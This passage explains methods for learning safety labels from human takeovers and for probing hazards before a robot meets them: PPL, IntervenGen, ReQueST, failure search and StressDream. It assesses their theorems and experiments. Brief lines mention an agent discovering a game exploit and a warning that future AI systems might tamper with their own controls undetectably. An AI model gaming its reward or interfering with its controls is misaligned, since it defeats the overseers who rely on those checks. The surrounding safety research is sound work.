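4. The system also works out what the agent would have done in that state and predicts the next L states on that path. For the current state and each of the L predicted ones, it stores a comparison: the supervisor's action is better than the agent's.

L is called the *preference horizon*. If L is 4, a takeover that lasts ten steps produces 50 comparisons.

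The policy then trains on both sets of data. It imitates the supervisor's actions in the states where the supervisor was in control. For each comparison, it also minimizes

−log σ(β log π(a_h | s) − β log π(a_n | s)),

where a_h is the supervisor's action, a_n is the agent's, π gives the policy's probability for each, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the policy gives the agent's action a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor's 0.1, the error is 0.80. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.59.

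PPL stores nothing when the supervisor does not intervene, so a danger the supervisor overlooks is missing from its data rather than labelled safe.

The supervisor never acts in the predicted states, so PPL reuses the correction from the current one. In this invented example, a delivery robot moves one metre per step towards a road three metres wide while a bus approaches, and the supervisor's correction is "stop":

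| Position | Stored comparison | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Two metres from the kerb (now) | "Stop" beats "forward" | Yes |
| One metre from the kerb | "Stop" beats "forward" | Yes |
| At the kerb | "Stop" beats "forward" | Yes |
| One metre into the road | "Stop" beats "forward" | Doubtful, and reversing would be better than either |
| Two metres into the road | "Stop" beats "forward" | No, because the robot would stop in front of the bus |

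With L = 2, every comparison is right, but none covers the road. With L = 4, the data include two positions in the road, which an attentive supervisor would never let the robot reach, and one of them has the wrong label.

### What the theorem proves

Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the trained agent can be than the supervisor. If J is the expected total reward, π_h the supervisor's policy and π_n the agent's, then for a small enough β

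J(π_h) − J(π_n) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist),

where O means "at most, up to a constant factor". The three errors are:

- ε, the optimization error. This is the agent's average error on the stored comparisons minus the error that the supervisor's own policy would have on them.
- δ_pref, the label error. At each state in the comparisons, this measures how far the stored pairs of actions differ from the pairs that the supervisor and the agent would have chosen in that state. The result is an average over those states.
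- δ_dist, the coverage error. This is the distance between the agent's visitation distribution and the distribution of states in the comparisons.

The last two use *total variation*, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Cai and colleagues say that a longer L lowers δ_dist, because it adds states that the agent was about to visit, and raises δ_pref, because the correction fits later states less well. Both claims are plausible, but the theorem proves neither, since L does not appear in the bound and the proof takes the two errors as given. A longer L could even raise δ_dist. The predicted path assumes that the agent repeats one action, so after enough steps it may contain states that the agent would never reach.

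The bound is also too loose to guarantee much in practice. Its full form is

J(π_h) − J(π_n) ≤ U/(1 − γ) × [√((ε + 4(βM + log 2)δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8) + 2δ_dist].

U is the largest difference in future reward between two actions in the same state, γ is the discount factor, and M limits how much the log-probabilities of two actions can differ. The gap can never exceed U/(1 − γ) anyway, so the theorem adds information only when the bracket is below 1. With β at 0.1 and ε at 0, a δ_pref of about 0.07 is enough to push the bracket above 1. A δ_dist of 0.5 is also enough, and a good agent could easily exceed that because the comparisons come from states around takeovers, which it seldom visits. The theorem is therefore more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a bound on the gap.

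It also measures the agent against the supervisor, so an agent with a gap of zero would do as well as a supervisor who drives past the garage exit without knowing about the reversing cars.

### Driving tests

Five university students with driving licences supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic. Each method trained for 10,000 steps, and the researchers then tested the car in new environments without a supervisor:

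| Method | Human-controlled steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), an earlier method, uses learned values to discourage actions that lead to takeovers. PPL used 41% fewer human-controlled steps than PVP and succeeded much more often, but less often than the human drivers, who reached the destination 95% of the time.

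The improvement could have come from the preview or from the extra labels. A second set of tests, with a trained neural network as the supervisor, helps to separate the two. PPL succeeded 81% of the time with the comparisons and 42% without them, although the supervisor used the predicted path to decide when to take over in both cases.

The form of the labels also mattered. When the agent imitated the supervisor's action in the predicted states, success was 36%, lower than with no labels there. This is probably because imitation treats the old correction as the right action in a new state, while a comparison treats it only as better than what the agent was doing.

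In a separate test of different horizons, the success rate peaked at L = 4 after both 10,000 and 15,000 training steps. This supports the predicted trade-off, although we can't tell from the success rate which of the two errors changed. Cai and colleagues do not state whether a person or a network supervised this test. Four steps are 0.4 seconds of driving, so the labels spread a very short way.

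The researchers also added random noise to the predicted states. PPL still outperformed every other method with noise of up to 25% of the state's size in driving and in a task where a robot arm wiped a table. When the arm had to place a metal ring over a cylinder, PPL outperformed the others with noise of up to 12.5%.

Real prediction errors may be less random. One of the predictors assumes that all other vehicles stay still. Using it lowered the success rate only from 81% to 78% in the tests, but at the garage exit it would always show a clear path. A preview should help more when the supervisor misjudges the robot. At the Tallinn crossing, someone who assumed that the robot could read the signal might have seen the dots extend into the road and stopped it in time. All the PPL experiments were in simulation, so they can't show how well this works on a real street.

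### Labels at states the robot really reached

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tried previews with a real robot arm. The supervisor wears a headset that shows the arm's planned movement over the next 1.5 seconds in the real workspace. During a takeover, the policy keeps producing plans that the arm does not carry out. The system pairs each rejected plan with what the arm did over the same period, starting from the same position.

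This largely avoids PPL's label error, because the supervisor was in the state where the comparison applies. But the method lacks PPL's extra coverage, since it adds no comparisons at predicted states.

The researchers tested the preview and the comparisons separately on four tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. These are average success rates, with 25 attempts per task:

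| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% |
| Learn from comparisons | 31% | 54% |

The comparisons helped only when the supervisors had used the preview. Their effect also depended on how the researchers combined the data. With two previewed episodes and three ordinary ones, learning from comparisons fell to 12% while imitation rose to 52%. Jiang and colleagues did not test an explanation for this result, which gives engineers a good reason to check such labels before adding them to an existing log.

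Policies trained on previewed corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements during successful attempts. That count excluded recoveries from actual errors. A preview lets people intervene earlier, so the data probably contain fewer examples of how to recover from errors.

An intervention may also provide information about the states before it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) compares two assumptions using 876 corrections from 120 people. Under the first, the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each state is better than every later one, and 20 states before a takeover produce 190 pairwise comparisons. Under the second, the behaviour improves and then gets worse, and the training procedure has to estimate when it peaked.

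Comparisons from before the takeover were particularly good for predicting when people would intervene, while those from after it were better for inferring what people wanted the robot to do. This could help with the robot that runs out of battery halfway across a road, because its stall would produce comparisons all the way back to the near pavement. However, the comparisons would rank the decision to set out as the best moment of the trip, even though setting out was the mistake.

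### New mistakes and adapted recoveries

Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, generate whole new interventions in a simulator. They start with a robot arm that has the wrong idea of where an object is, for example because its sensors are noisy. A person watches it fail, takes over and shows it how to recover. The system then repeats the following steps without the person:

1. It places the object somewhere new and gives the robot a new wrong position for it.
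2. It runs the robot's own policy until contact with the object reveals a mistake.
3. It picks one of the recorded recoveries at random and shifts it to match the object's new position.
4. It moves the arm in a straight line to the start of the shifted recovery and replays the recovery.
5. If the robot completes the task, it adds the recovery to the training data but leaves out the mistake.

For instance, if a recorded recovery began with the gripper 3 centimetres to the right of a peg, the new recovery begins with the gripper 3 centimetres to the right of the new peg.

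Hoque and colleagues turned ten human interventions into 1,000 synthetic ones for each task. In the three main tasks, the robot had to fit a nut over a peg, assemble two parts, or put a pod in a coffee machine:

| Training data added to the original policy | Nut | Two parts | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Ten human interventions | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 synthetic demonstrations, made from ten human ones | 64% | 16% | 18% |
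| 1,000 synthetic interventions without new mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
| 1,000 synthetic interventions with new mistakes | 98% | 70% | 80% |

Each figure is for the best version of the policy during training, which probably inflates every figure a little, but the gains are still very large. The difference between the last two rows shows the value of letting the policy make its own new mistakes. One reason, according to *RaC* (2025), is that a policy's mistakes depend closely on the policy, so failures that people stage in advance are unlikely to match them.

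In a fourth simulated task, a nut's handle could be on either of two sides, but the robot could not tell which. The original policy always succeeded when the handle was on the familiar side and never when it was on the other. After training on synthetic interventions, the robot succeeded 92% of the time with the familiar side and 88% with the other. In a fifth task, a policy trained only in simulation grasped a real block in nine of ten trials, while the original policy failed in all ten.

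A synthetic intervention is less useful than a human one. In the two-part task, 100 synthetic interventions gave 24% success and 100 human ones gave 46%. But collecting 100 human interventions took 30 minutes, while collecting ten took under 4 minutes. Expanding those ten to 5,000 raised success to 88%.

These results depend on fairly convenient conditions. The objects were rigid, the system knew their true positions while it generated data, and the robot learned the true position on contact. When the robot got only partial information on contact, success fell to 90% for the nut and 66% for the two parts. Shifting a recovery works for a peg that has moved 5 centimetres, but it would be less reliable for a pedestrian, who may react differently to each approach.

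### Replacing the person

Newer systems automate the recovery as well. *SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) saves the simulator's state at each stage of a task. If the robot fails, a planning program restarts from the most advanced stage and tries to finish the task, going back to earlier stages if necessary. The program recovered 98.9% of failed attempts. Training on these recoveries with HG-DAgger raised average success across seven tasks from 67% to 82%, without any human takeovers.

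In *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent instead develops recovery skills from failures in a simulated copy of the workplace. The agent can still ask a person for help when the real robots need it.

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) spreads the data more simply, by adding noise that matches the errors the policy is likely to make. In its tests, HG-DAgger raised success from 79.9% to 87.3% over five rounds of interventions, and policies trained with the added noise did even better. The supervisor in these tests was a program that stepped in when the robot was stuck or close to a collision.

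Many of these systems check a correction by running it. *F4R* (2026) describes keeping only simulated corrections that succeed. In *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a language model proposes interventions, and the system tests them by running the task again. This removes bad labels but can introduce another selection effect. If a robot makes 500 mild and 500 severe mistakes, and the available recoveries work on 90% of the mild ones and 10% of the severe ones, the filtered data contain 450 mild cases and only 50 severe ones, and those 50 are the severe cases that were easiest to fix.

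Synthetic corrections can also go out of date. *UniIntervene++* discusses an earlier system that had a fixed recovery policy but still needed human takeovers during training. This was probably because the robot's policy kept changing and reached failures that the recovery policy did not cover.

### Which hazards gain labels?

PPL and IntervenGen multiply the danger labels that a hazard already has. In the invented log of a million steps, the busy crossing had 810 danger labels, the flooded underpass 8, the garage exit 9 and the tram crossing none. If each label came from a takeover that lasted one step, PPL with L = 4 would turn them into 4,050, 40, 45 and 0 comparisons, respectively.

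The underpass would probably benefit the most, since its main problem is a lack of examples. But its 40 comparisons would all come from within 0.4 seconds of the same eight takeovers, so they would be much less informative than 40 separate visits. Engineers could add variety with synthetic interventions, simulating deeper water or a different approach and adapting the eight recorded recoveries.

At the garage exit, PPL would at least leave out the 991 wrong "safe" labels. An engineer might also work out from the nine interventions that reversing cars are the problem, and simulate a thousand more cases. But if r were zero there, there would be no correction to copy or recovery to adapt.

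SimPT looks for attempts that fail the simulator's test of success, so it does not need a supervisor to recognise a danger and could catch failures that a tired supervisor would miss. But people still have to write that test. If it checks only whether the parcel arrived, a robot that passes behind a reversing car and delivers the parcel counts as a success, and no recovery follows.

Somebody would have to add trams to the simulator before the robot could make a mistake at the tram crossing, so they would have to choose that hazard without an intervention that identified it. A robot trained on many variations of the busy crossing might still stop for a tram, since both crossings involve large vehicles on a fixed path. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Hoque and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by leaving one type of hazard out of the interventions and measuring how the trained policy handled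 it.

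## Can hazards be labelled before an agent meets them?

No robot in the invented log has visited the tram crossing, so no supervisor has had a reason to stop one there. But most supervisors would know that a robot should never wait on tram tracks. Engineers can collect this knowledge by *probing*, which means deliberately producing or imagining dangerous states for people to label.

### Labels for imagined journeys

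Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a probing method called ReQueST. It works like this:

1. An agent moves around, usually at random, and engineers use the recordings to train an *environment model*, or world model, to predict the effect of each action.
2. The system uses the model to generate an imagined *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions that never happened.
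3. A user labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. An ensemble of networks trains on all the labels so far, and the system returns to stage 2.
5. Once the user is satisfied with the networks' predictions, an agent uses them and the environment model to plan its actions.

The agent uses predicted rewards to plan. In one test, the reward was 1 for a good step, 0 for a neutral step and −10 for an unsafe step. If the networks predict a 20% chance that a step is good and a 10% chance that it is unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the agent will tend to avoid it.

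Labelling takes the user's time, so the system has to choose its trajectories well. ReQueST uses four rules and generates a separate trajectory for each:

| Rule | What it selects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest uncertainty | Steps on which the networks disagree most | The label is likely to change their predictions |
| Highest predicted reward | Steps the networks rate as best | Some may be bad steps that the networks mistake for good ones |
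| Lowest predicted reward | Steps the networks rate as worst | Ordinary behaviour provides few examples of danger |
| Greatest novelty | Steps least like those already labelled | The networks' disagreement can be a poor guide, especially early on |

On their own, these rules could select scenes that make no sense. The system therefore looks for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

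where J is the score under one of the rules, p is the probability of the trajectory according to the environment model, and λ sets how much realism matters. With invented scores for three imagined trips by a delivery robot, the totals would be:

| Imagined trip | J | log p | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along a familiar pavement | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| Up to a tram crossing | 5 | −2 | 5 | 4.8 | −1 |
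| Through a wall and onto the tracks | 9 | −50 | 9 | 4 | −141 |

The system requests a label for the impossible trip through the wall when λ is 0, and for a pavement that supervisors have seen thousands of times when λ is 3. It requests one for the tram crossing only at the middle setting. This also requires the environment model to be able to generate a tram crossing, although the robots have never recorded one.

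### A trap in the far corner

One of ReQueST's tests closely resembles the tram crossing problem. A simulated agent had to reach a goal in a square area while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the final test it started in the upper right corner, close to the trap, and had to go around it.

The agent could move at most 0.01 of the square's width per step, and an episode lasted at most 1,000 steps. If its moves were random and independent, it would typically end up within about 0.3 widths of where it started, so it would rarely reach the trap during training.

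Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that used labels only for states the agent had visited. In one the agent moved at random, and in the other it pursued the reward it had learned so far. Neither method ever succeeded from the new starting point or learned to recognise any unsafe state, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's networks classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

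When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes did worse. The agent's real visits were at least as informative as imagined ones, because they covered the states that mattered.

The result has two major limitations. The users were programs that always gave the correct label, so the test does not show whether people can judge imagined scenes. The researchers also wrote the rule of movement into this test's environment model themselves instead of having the model learn it. They set λ to 0 and used imagined trajectories of a single step, which could end anywhere in the square, including inside the trap, although a real step covered only 0.01 of the square's width.

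In effect, the researchers gave the system a complete map, including places it had not visited, and let it query any point. Reddy and colleagues describe the set-up as a sanity check. It shows that labels from unvisited places can prevent accidents there, but not that a model trained on visited places can generate the unvisited ones.

Their other two tests don't fill this gap. In one, a classifier had to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 after training in an environment that contained only 5 to 9, but the model that generated the imagined digits had trained on all ten. In the other, a car racing game, the researchers did train the environment model on the agent's own recordings, and ReQueST clearly beat the methods limited to real visits. However, the starting conditions were the same in training and testing, and the recordings came from random driving, which may well have included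 leaving the road.

The racing game still provides evidence about which questions to ask. Removing the rule that looks for the lowest predicted reward hurt results more than removing any other rule, because the car rarely left the road unless the system looked for cases where it did. Realism also mattered more here than in the square. With λ at 0, the imagined drives were harder to interpret, and the method worked best when every imagined step had to follow the environment model.

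### Real people and a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent saw a simulated 3D arena through a camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate opened by stepping on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge, which counted as unsafe.

Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours in total steering through the arenas. They were told to explore as thoroughly as possible without falling. This produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each, which the researchers used to train the environment model.

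A contractor then watched imagined clips and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when it came too close to the edge. The first round used 500 clips of random behaviour. The second used 200 clips chosen for especially high or low predicted reward, so this version of ReQueST used only two of the four rules. The two rounds took 10 hours in total.

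| Method | Falls during training | Apples collected, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | More than 900, even in the best case | 3 |
| ReQueST | 3 to 20 times fewer | 2 |
| Random actions | No training | 1 |

All of ReQueST's falls during training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues say they made little effort to prevent these mistakes and that more careful explorers could bring the number close to zero. They also chose some of ReQueST's settings by testing trained agents in the arena. The training count excludes any falls in those tests, though the standard method also needed trial runs to choose its settings.

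In a further experiment, the researchers removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new environment model and collected new curves. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This supports a 2017 prediction by Saunders and colleagues that an agent with a good model of the world could learn about some dangers from safe experience alone. They compared such an agent to chemists, who avoid certain substances even though nobody has ever been exposed to them.

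The experiment worked because danger was visible in advance. The safe recordings showed the edge from many angles, and contractors marked a clip as dangerous as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so they did not need to see an imagined fall. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some hazards are not visible in advance. A robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until its gripper opens. They suggest collecting recordings with plastic cups instead, in the hope that the environment model generalizes.

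The Pong overseers had to wait for the agent to run into danger, whereas ReQueST can generate clips predicted to be dangerous at any time, however cautious the agent has become. But people must first explore enough of the environment to train the model, and in the 3D study this exploration took 16 times as long as the labelling.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Engineers who already have a simulator can search it directly for dangers. In the same 2017 paper, Saunders and colleagues suggested training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes. An agent may take a long time to master an environment but find its dangers quickly, because there are usually many easy ways to fail. Their Pong test included such an agent, but only to check a finished Blocker.

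An agent that fails very rarely is harder to test. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company that will accept at most one crash per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident that its cars meet this standard, the company would have to drive them at least 100 million miles.

One solution uses the failures of weaker agents. During training, the system records each starting condition, such as the shape of a race track, and whether the agent failed. A network then learns to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, the system draws many starting conditions at random and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. It repeats this until the agent fails.

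The researchers tried this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. Each figure for the first failure is the median of five agents:

| Episodes needed | Random testing | Guided by weaker agents |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| First failure, body | 110,000 | 33 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, car | 11,000 | 750 |
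| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, body | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The simulated body had trained for about 300,000 episodes. Random testing over the same number of episodes would have had roughly a 7% chance of finding no failures. Shorter tests, which are common in practice, would usually have found none.

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked better than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five bodies, because the agent had learned to handle those cases but still failed in others. A robot company that tests a new policy only on the situations behind past interventions could be misled in the same way.

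### From a search to a failure rate

A search that concentrates on dangerous conditions will find more failures than normal use would produce. The methods in the last two rows of the table correct for this with the same kind of weights that engineers can use on an intervention log. If a delivery robot makes one trip in 1,000 in thick fog, fails on 10% of those trips and never fails in clear weather, its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 trips.

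A random test of 200 trips has a 98% chance of finding no failures. If engineers make half of the 200 trips foggy, they should see about 10 failures. Fog is 500 times as common in this test as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 10/500 failures in 200 trips, or 1 in 10,000.

The correction again requires overlap. If the network gives fog a failure probability of zero, the search never tests it, and the estimated failure rate is also zero. A very low probability is almost as bad, because a short test will probably include no foggy trips and so underestimate the risk. In the human-body test, Uesato and colleagues reduced this problem by using a network that predicts a higher risk for starting conditions unlike any in its training data.

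The simulators needed so little compute that the estimates could also be checked against random tests of 5 million and 20 million episodes. The estimates agreed well with the results, which is good evidence that the search did not miss a large share of the failures in these two environments.

Still, the method depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the finished one, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. But the Road Runner agent found its new exploit only late in training, so the failures of much earlier agents would probably have included few or no examples of it.

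### Newer searches

Recent methods can search for hazards without a hand-built simulator. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) uses world models that generate video. Such a model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a video of what might follow a robot's planned actions. Depending on the noise, a bag dropped from a height may spill in one video and stay full in another. If only 1% of videos show a spill, there is about a 90% chance that none of ten random videos will show one.

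StressDream adjusts the noise to make a chosen outcome more likely. The user describes the outcome in words, such as "a collision occurs". A vision-language model estimates how well the video fits the description, and the program changes the noise step by step to raise that estimate. A second term keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Like λ in ReQueST, this term stops the search from producing impossible scenes. In a test with a simulated car whose true behaviour the researchers knew, leaving it out produced many false alarms.

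The researchers also used StressDream on 100 recorded failures by a robot arm. It raised the share of failures that appeared in the generated videos from 54% to 94%. Because every recording was a failure, this result does not show how often the method would predict failure for safe actions. However, in examples from Seo and colleagues, StressDream generated a spill from an open bag of coffee but not from a closed one or from an open bag of sticky sweets.

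They then applied the method to successful demonstrations. Demonstrations that StressDream could turn into plausible failures counted a tenth as much in training. The robot's success rate was 71%, compared with 39% when all demonstrations counted equally. Some of the down-weighted demonstrations had probably succeeded by luck, so this is a promising way to use near-misses without anyone having to notice them at the time.

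*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a safety filter entirely inside a world model, treating any image from the model's training data as a possible hazard. A user can later specify a hazard with an image instead of words, such as a picture of objects in a certain part of a table, and the filter adapts without retraining. This lets people add a hazard before the robot has caused any harm. But a picture of a tram might be of little use if the world model had never trained on trams.

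Other searches change the objects a robot handles. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail. The search found catastrophic failures that standard tests had missed in grasping, inserting parts and handling jointed objects. Because it varies only shape, it can test a mug with a slightly different handle but can't include hazards such as a person reaching for the mug at the same moment as the robot.

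### Gaps in the simulated world

A probe can only show people what the simulator or environment model can generate. StressDream tested this limit directly by trying to produce collisions with two versions of the same driving model, one of which had received extra training on collisions. The version that had not trained on collisions could not generate them even when StressDream steered it towards them, and it did worse than random sampling from the other version.

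*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its world model, Prophet, generated realistic failures after *fine-tuning* (further training on a narrower set of data) on successful demonstrations only. However, these failures included stopping short of an object or drifting away after touching it, which a model can produce by recombining movements from its training data. To generate a collision, a model also needs information about what happens to two cars on impact. Prophet's earlier training may also have helped.

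For the invented log, this suggests that probing could help more at the garage exit than at the tram crossing. About 10 of the 1,000 visits to the exit ended in a collision. A world model trained on the video would have those examples, even though they are labelled "safe" in the log, and a search for collisions could produce more. The tram crossing does not appear in the video. A world model trained on video from many cities might be able to generate a tram, but someone would still have to think to ask for one, or a novelty rule would have to produce one by chance.

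World models also get familiar failures wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether they reproduce the errors a robot makes, the stage of the task at which it makes them, and the changes in a scene that turn success into failure. Suppose a real robot starts to drop cups when the table moves by 4 centimetres, but the simulated robot doesn't until 10. Engineers will then wrongly approve the robot for the distances in between. The benchmark found substantial gaps across seven world models.

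Environment models can also generate hazards where there are none. In a second version of the 3D arena, the agent had to avoid two red blocks. If the blocks were not visible at the start of an episode, the model generated them in arbitrary places. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this by starting the agent where it could see the blocks.

Other people are particularly difficult to simulate. Saunders and colleagues argue that simulating them is infeasible for many tasks, because people change their strategy in response to what a machine does. They also argue that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. At the garage exit, the danger depends on whether a driver notices the robot and how quickly they brake. A simulator in which drivers always brake in time would make a dangerous exit appear safe.

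### Errors in judging imagined scenes

People have more time to judge danger when they label imagined clips than when they supervise an agent live. In the 3D study, contractors spent roughly a minute on each clip, which covered less than a second of play. A live supervisor has to recognise danger early enough to act, but a labeller has no such deadline. At the garage exit, a labeller could also see the car come out from behind the hedge before choosing a label.

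Poor image quality can cancel this advantage. Apples in the 3D study sometimes shimmered in and out of view, and long clips could turn into a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a 0 both when a clip became too blurry to understand and when the agent was looking at a blank wall, so an unreadable danger got the same value as a harmless view. Storing a 0 for an unwatched step in an intervention log is the same mistake. A separate "cannot tell" label would have kept the unreadable moments out of the training data.

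Clips from a search for failures may also make people too cautious. A clip that ends in a crash shows that a crash is possible, but not how likely it is. Almost any road crossing could end badly in some plausible video. If people label every approach to a crossing as unsafe, a veto model trained on their labels may stop the robot at every kerb. To judge the risk, labellers would need to know how often the world model produces the crash when it isn't steered towards one, and that estimate depends on how accurate the model is.

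More time does not help people who lack the relevant knowledge. ReQueST assumes that people can recognise unsafe states or the states that lead to them. Rahtz and colleagues consider this reasonable for current tasks but warn that future AI systems might interfere with their own controls in ways that people cannot detect. The delivery robot that sets out with too little charge is a more ordinary example, because it looks safe in both real and imagined trips.

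### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the fog test had found no failures in 100 foggy trips and 100 clear ones. By the rule of three, the failure rate in fog is then probably below 3%. Only one trip in 1,000 is foggy, so fog would cause fewer than 3 failures per 100,000 trips. A test on randomly chosen trips would need about 100,000 trips to establish the same limit.

But this limit applies only to fog. For clear weather, the engineers have just 100 trips without a failure, so the failure rate there could be as high as 3%. Concentrating on one suspected hazard gives much stronger evidence about that hazard and slightly weaker evidence about everything else.

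A search such as StressDream's does not track how likely each scene is in normal use, so finding nothing puts no limit on the failure rate. Finding nothing can still be evidence that a particular hazard is absent, if the search would probably have found it. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a policy has a certain flaw, and the search finds such flaws 90% of the time when they are present. If it finds nothing, the chance of the flaw falls to 9%. If the search finds such flaws only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 44%. If the simulator cannot represent the flaw at all, the chance stays at 50%, however long the search runs.

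ReQueST's stopping rule has the same limitation. Reddy and colleagues suggest that users can stop when the best and worst imagined trajectories look right to them and the uncertain ones are hard even for a person to judge. At that point, the networks' predictions match the user's judgement of the scenes the environment model generates. If that model has never generated a tram, the user's satisfaction doesn't show that the networks would judge trams correctly.

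Engineers can estimate how good a search is by planting known flaws. They might train 20 policies that each fail in a different way, and count how many failures the search finds. If it finds 18, they have some reason to trust it with similar flaws. But they can only plant flaws they have thought of and can build into the simulator. The search will probably do worse on other flaws, and this test cannot measure how much worse.
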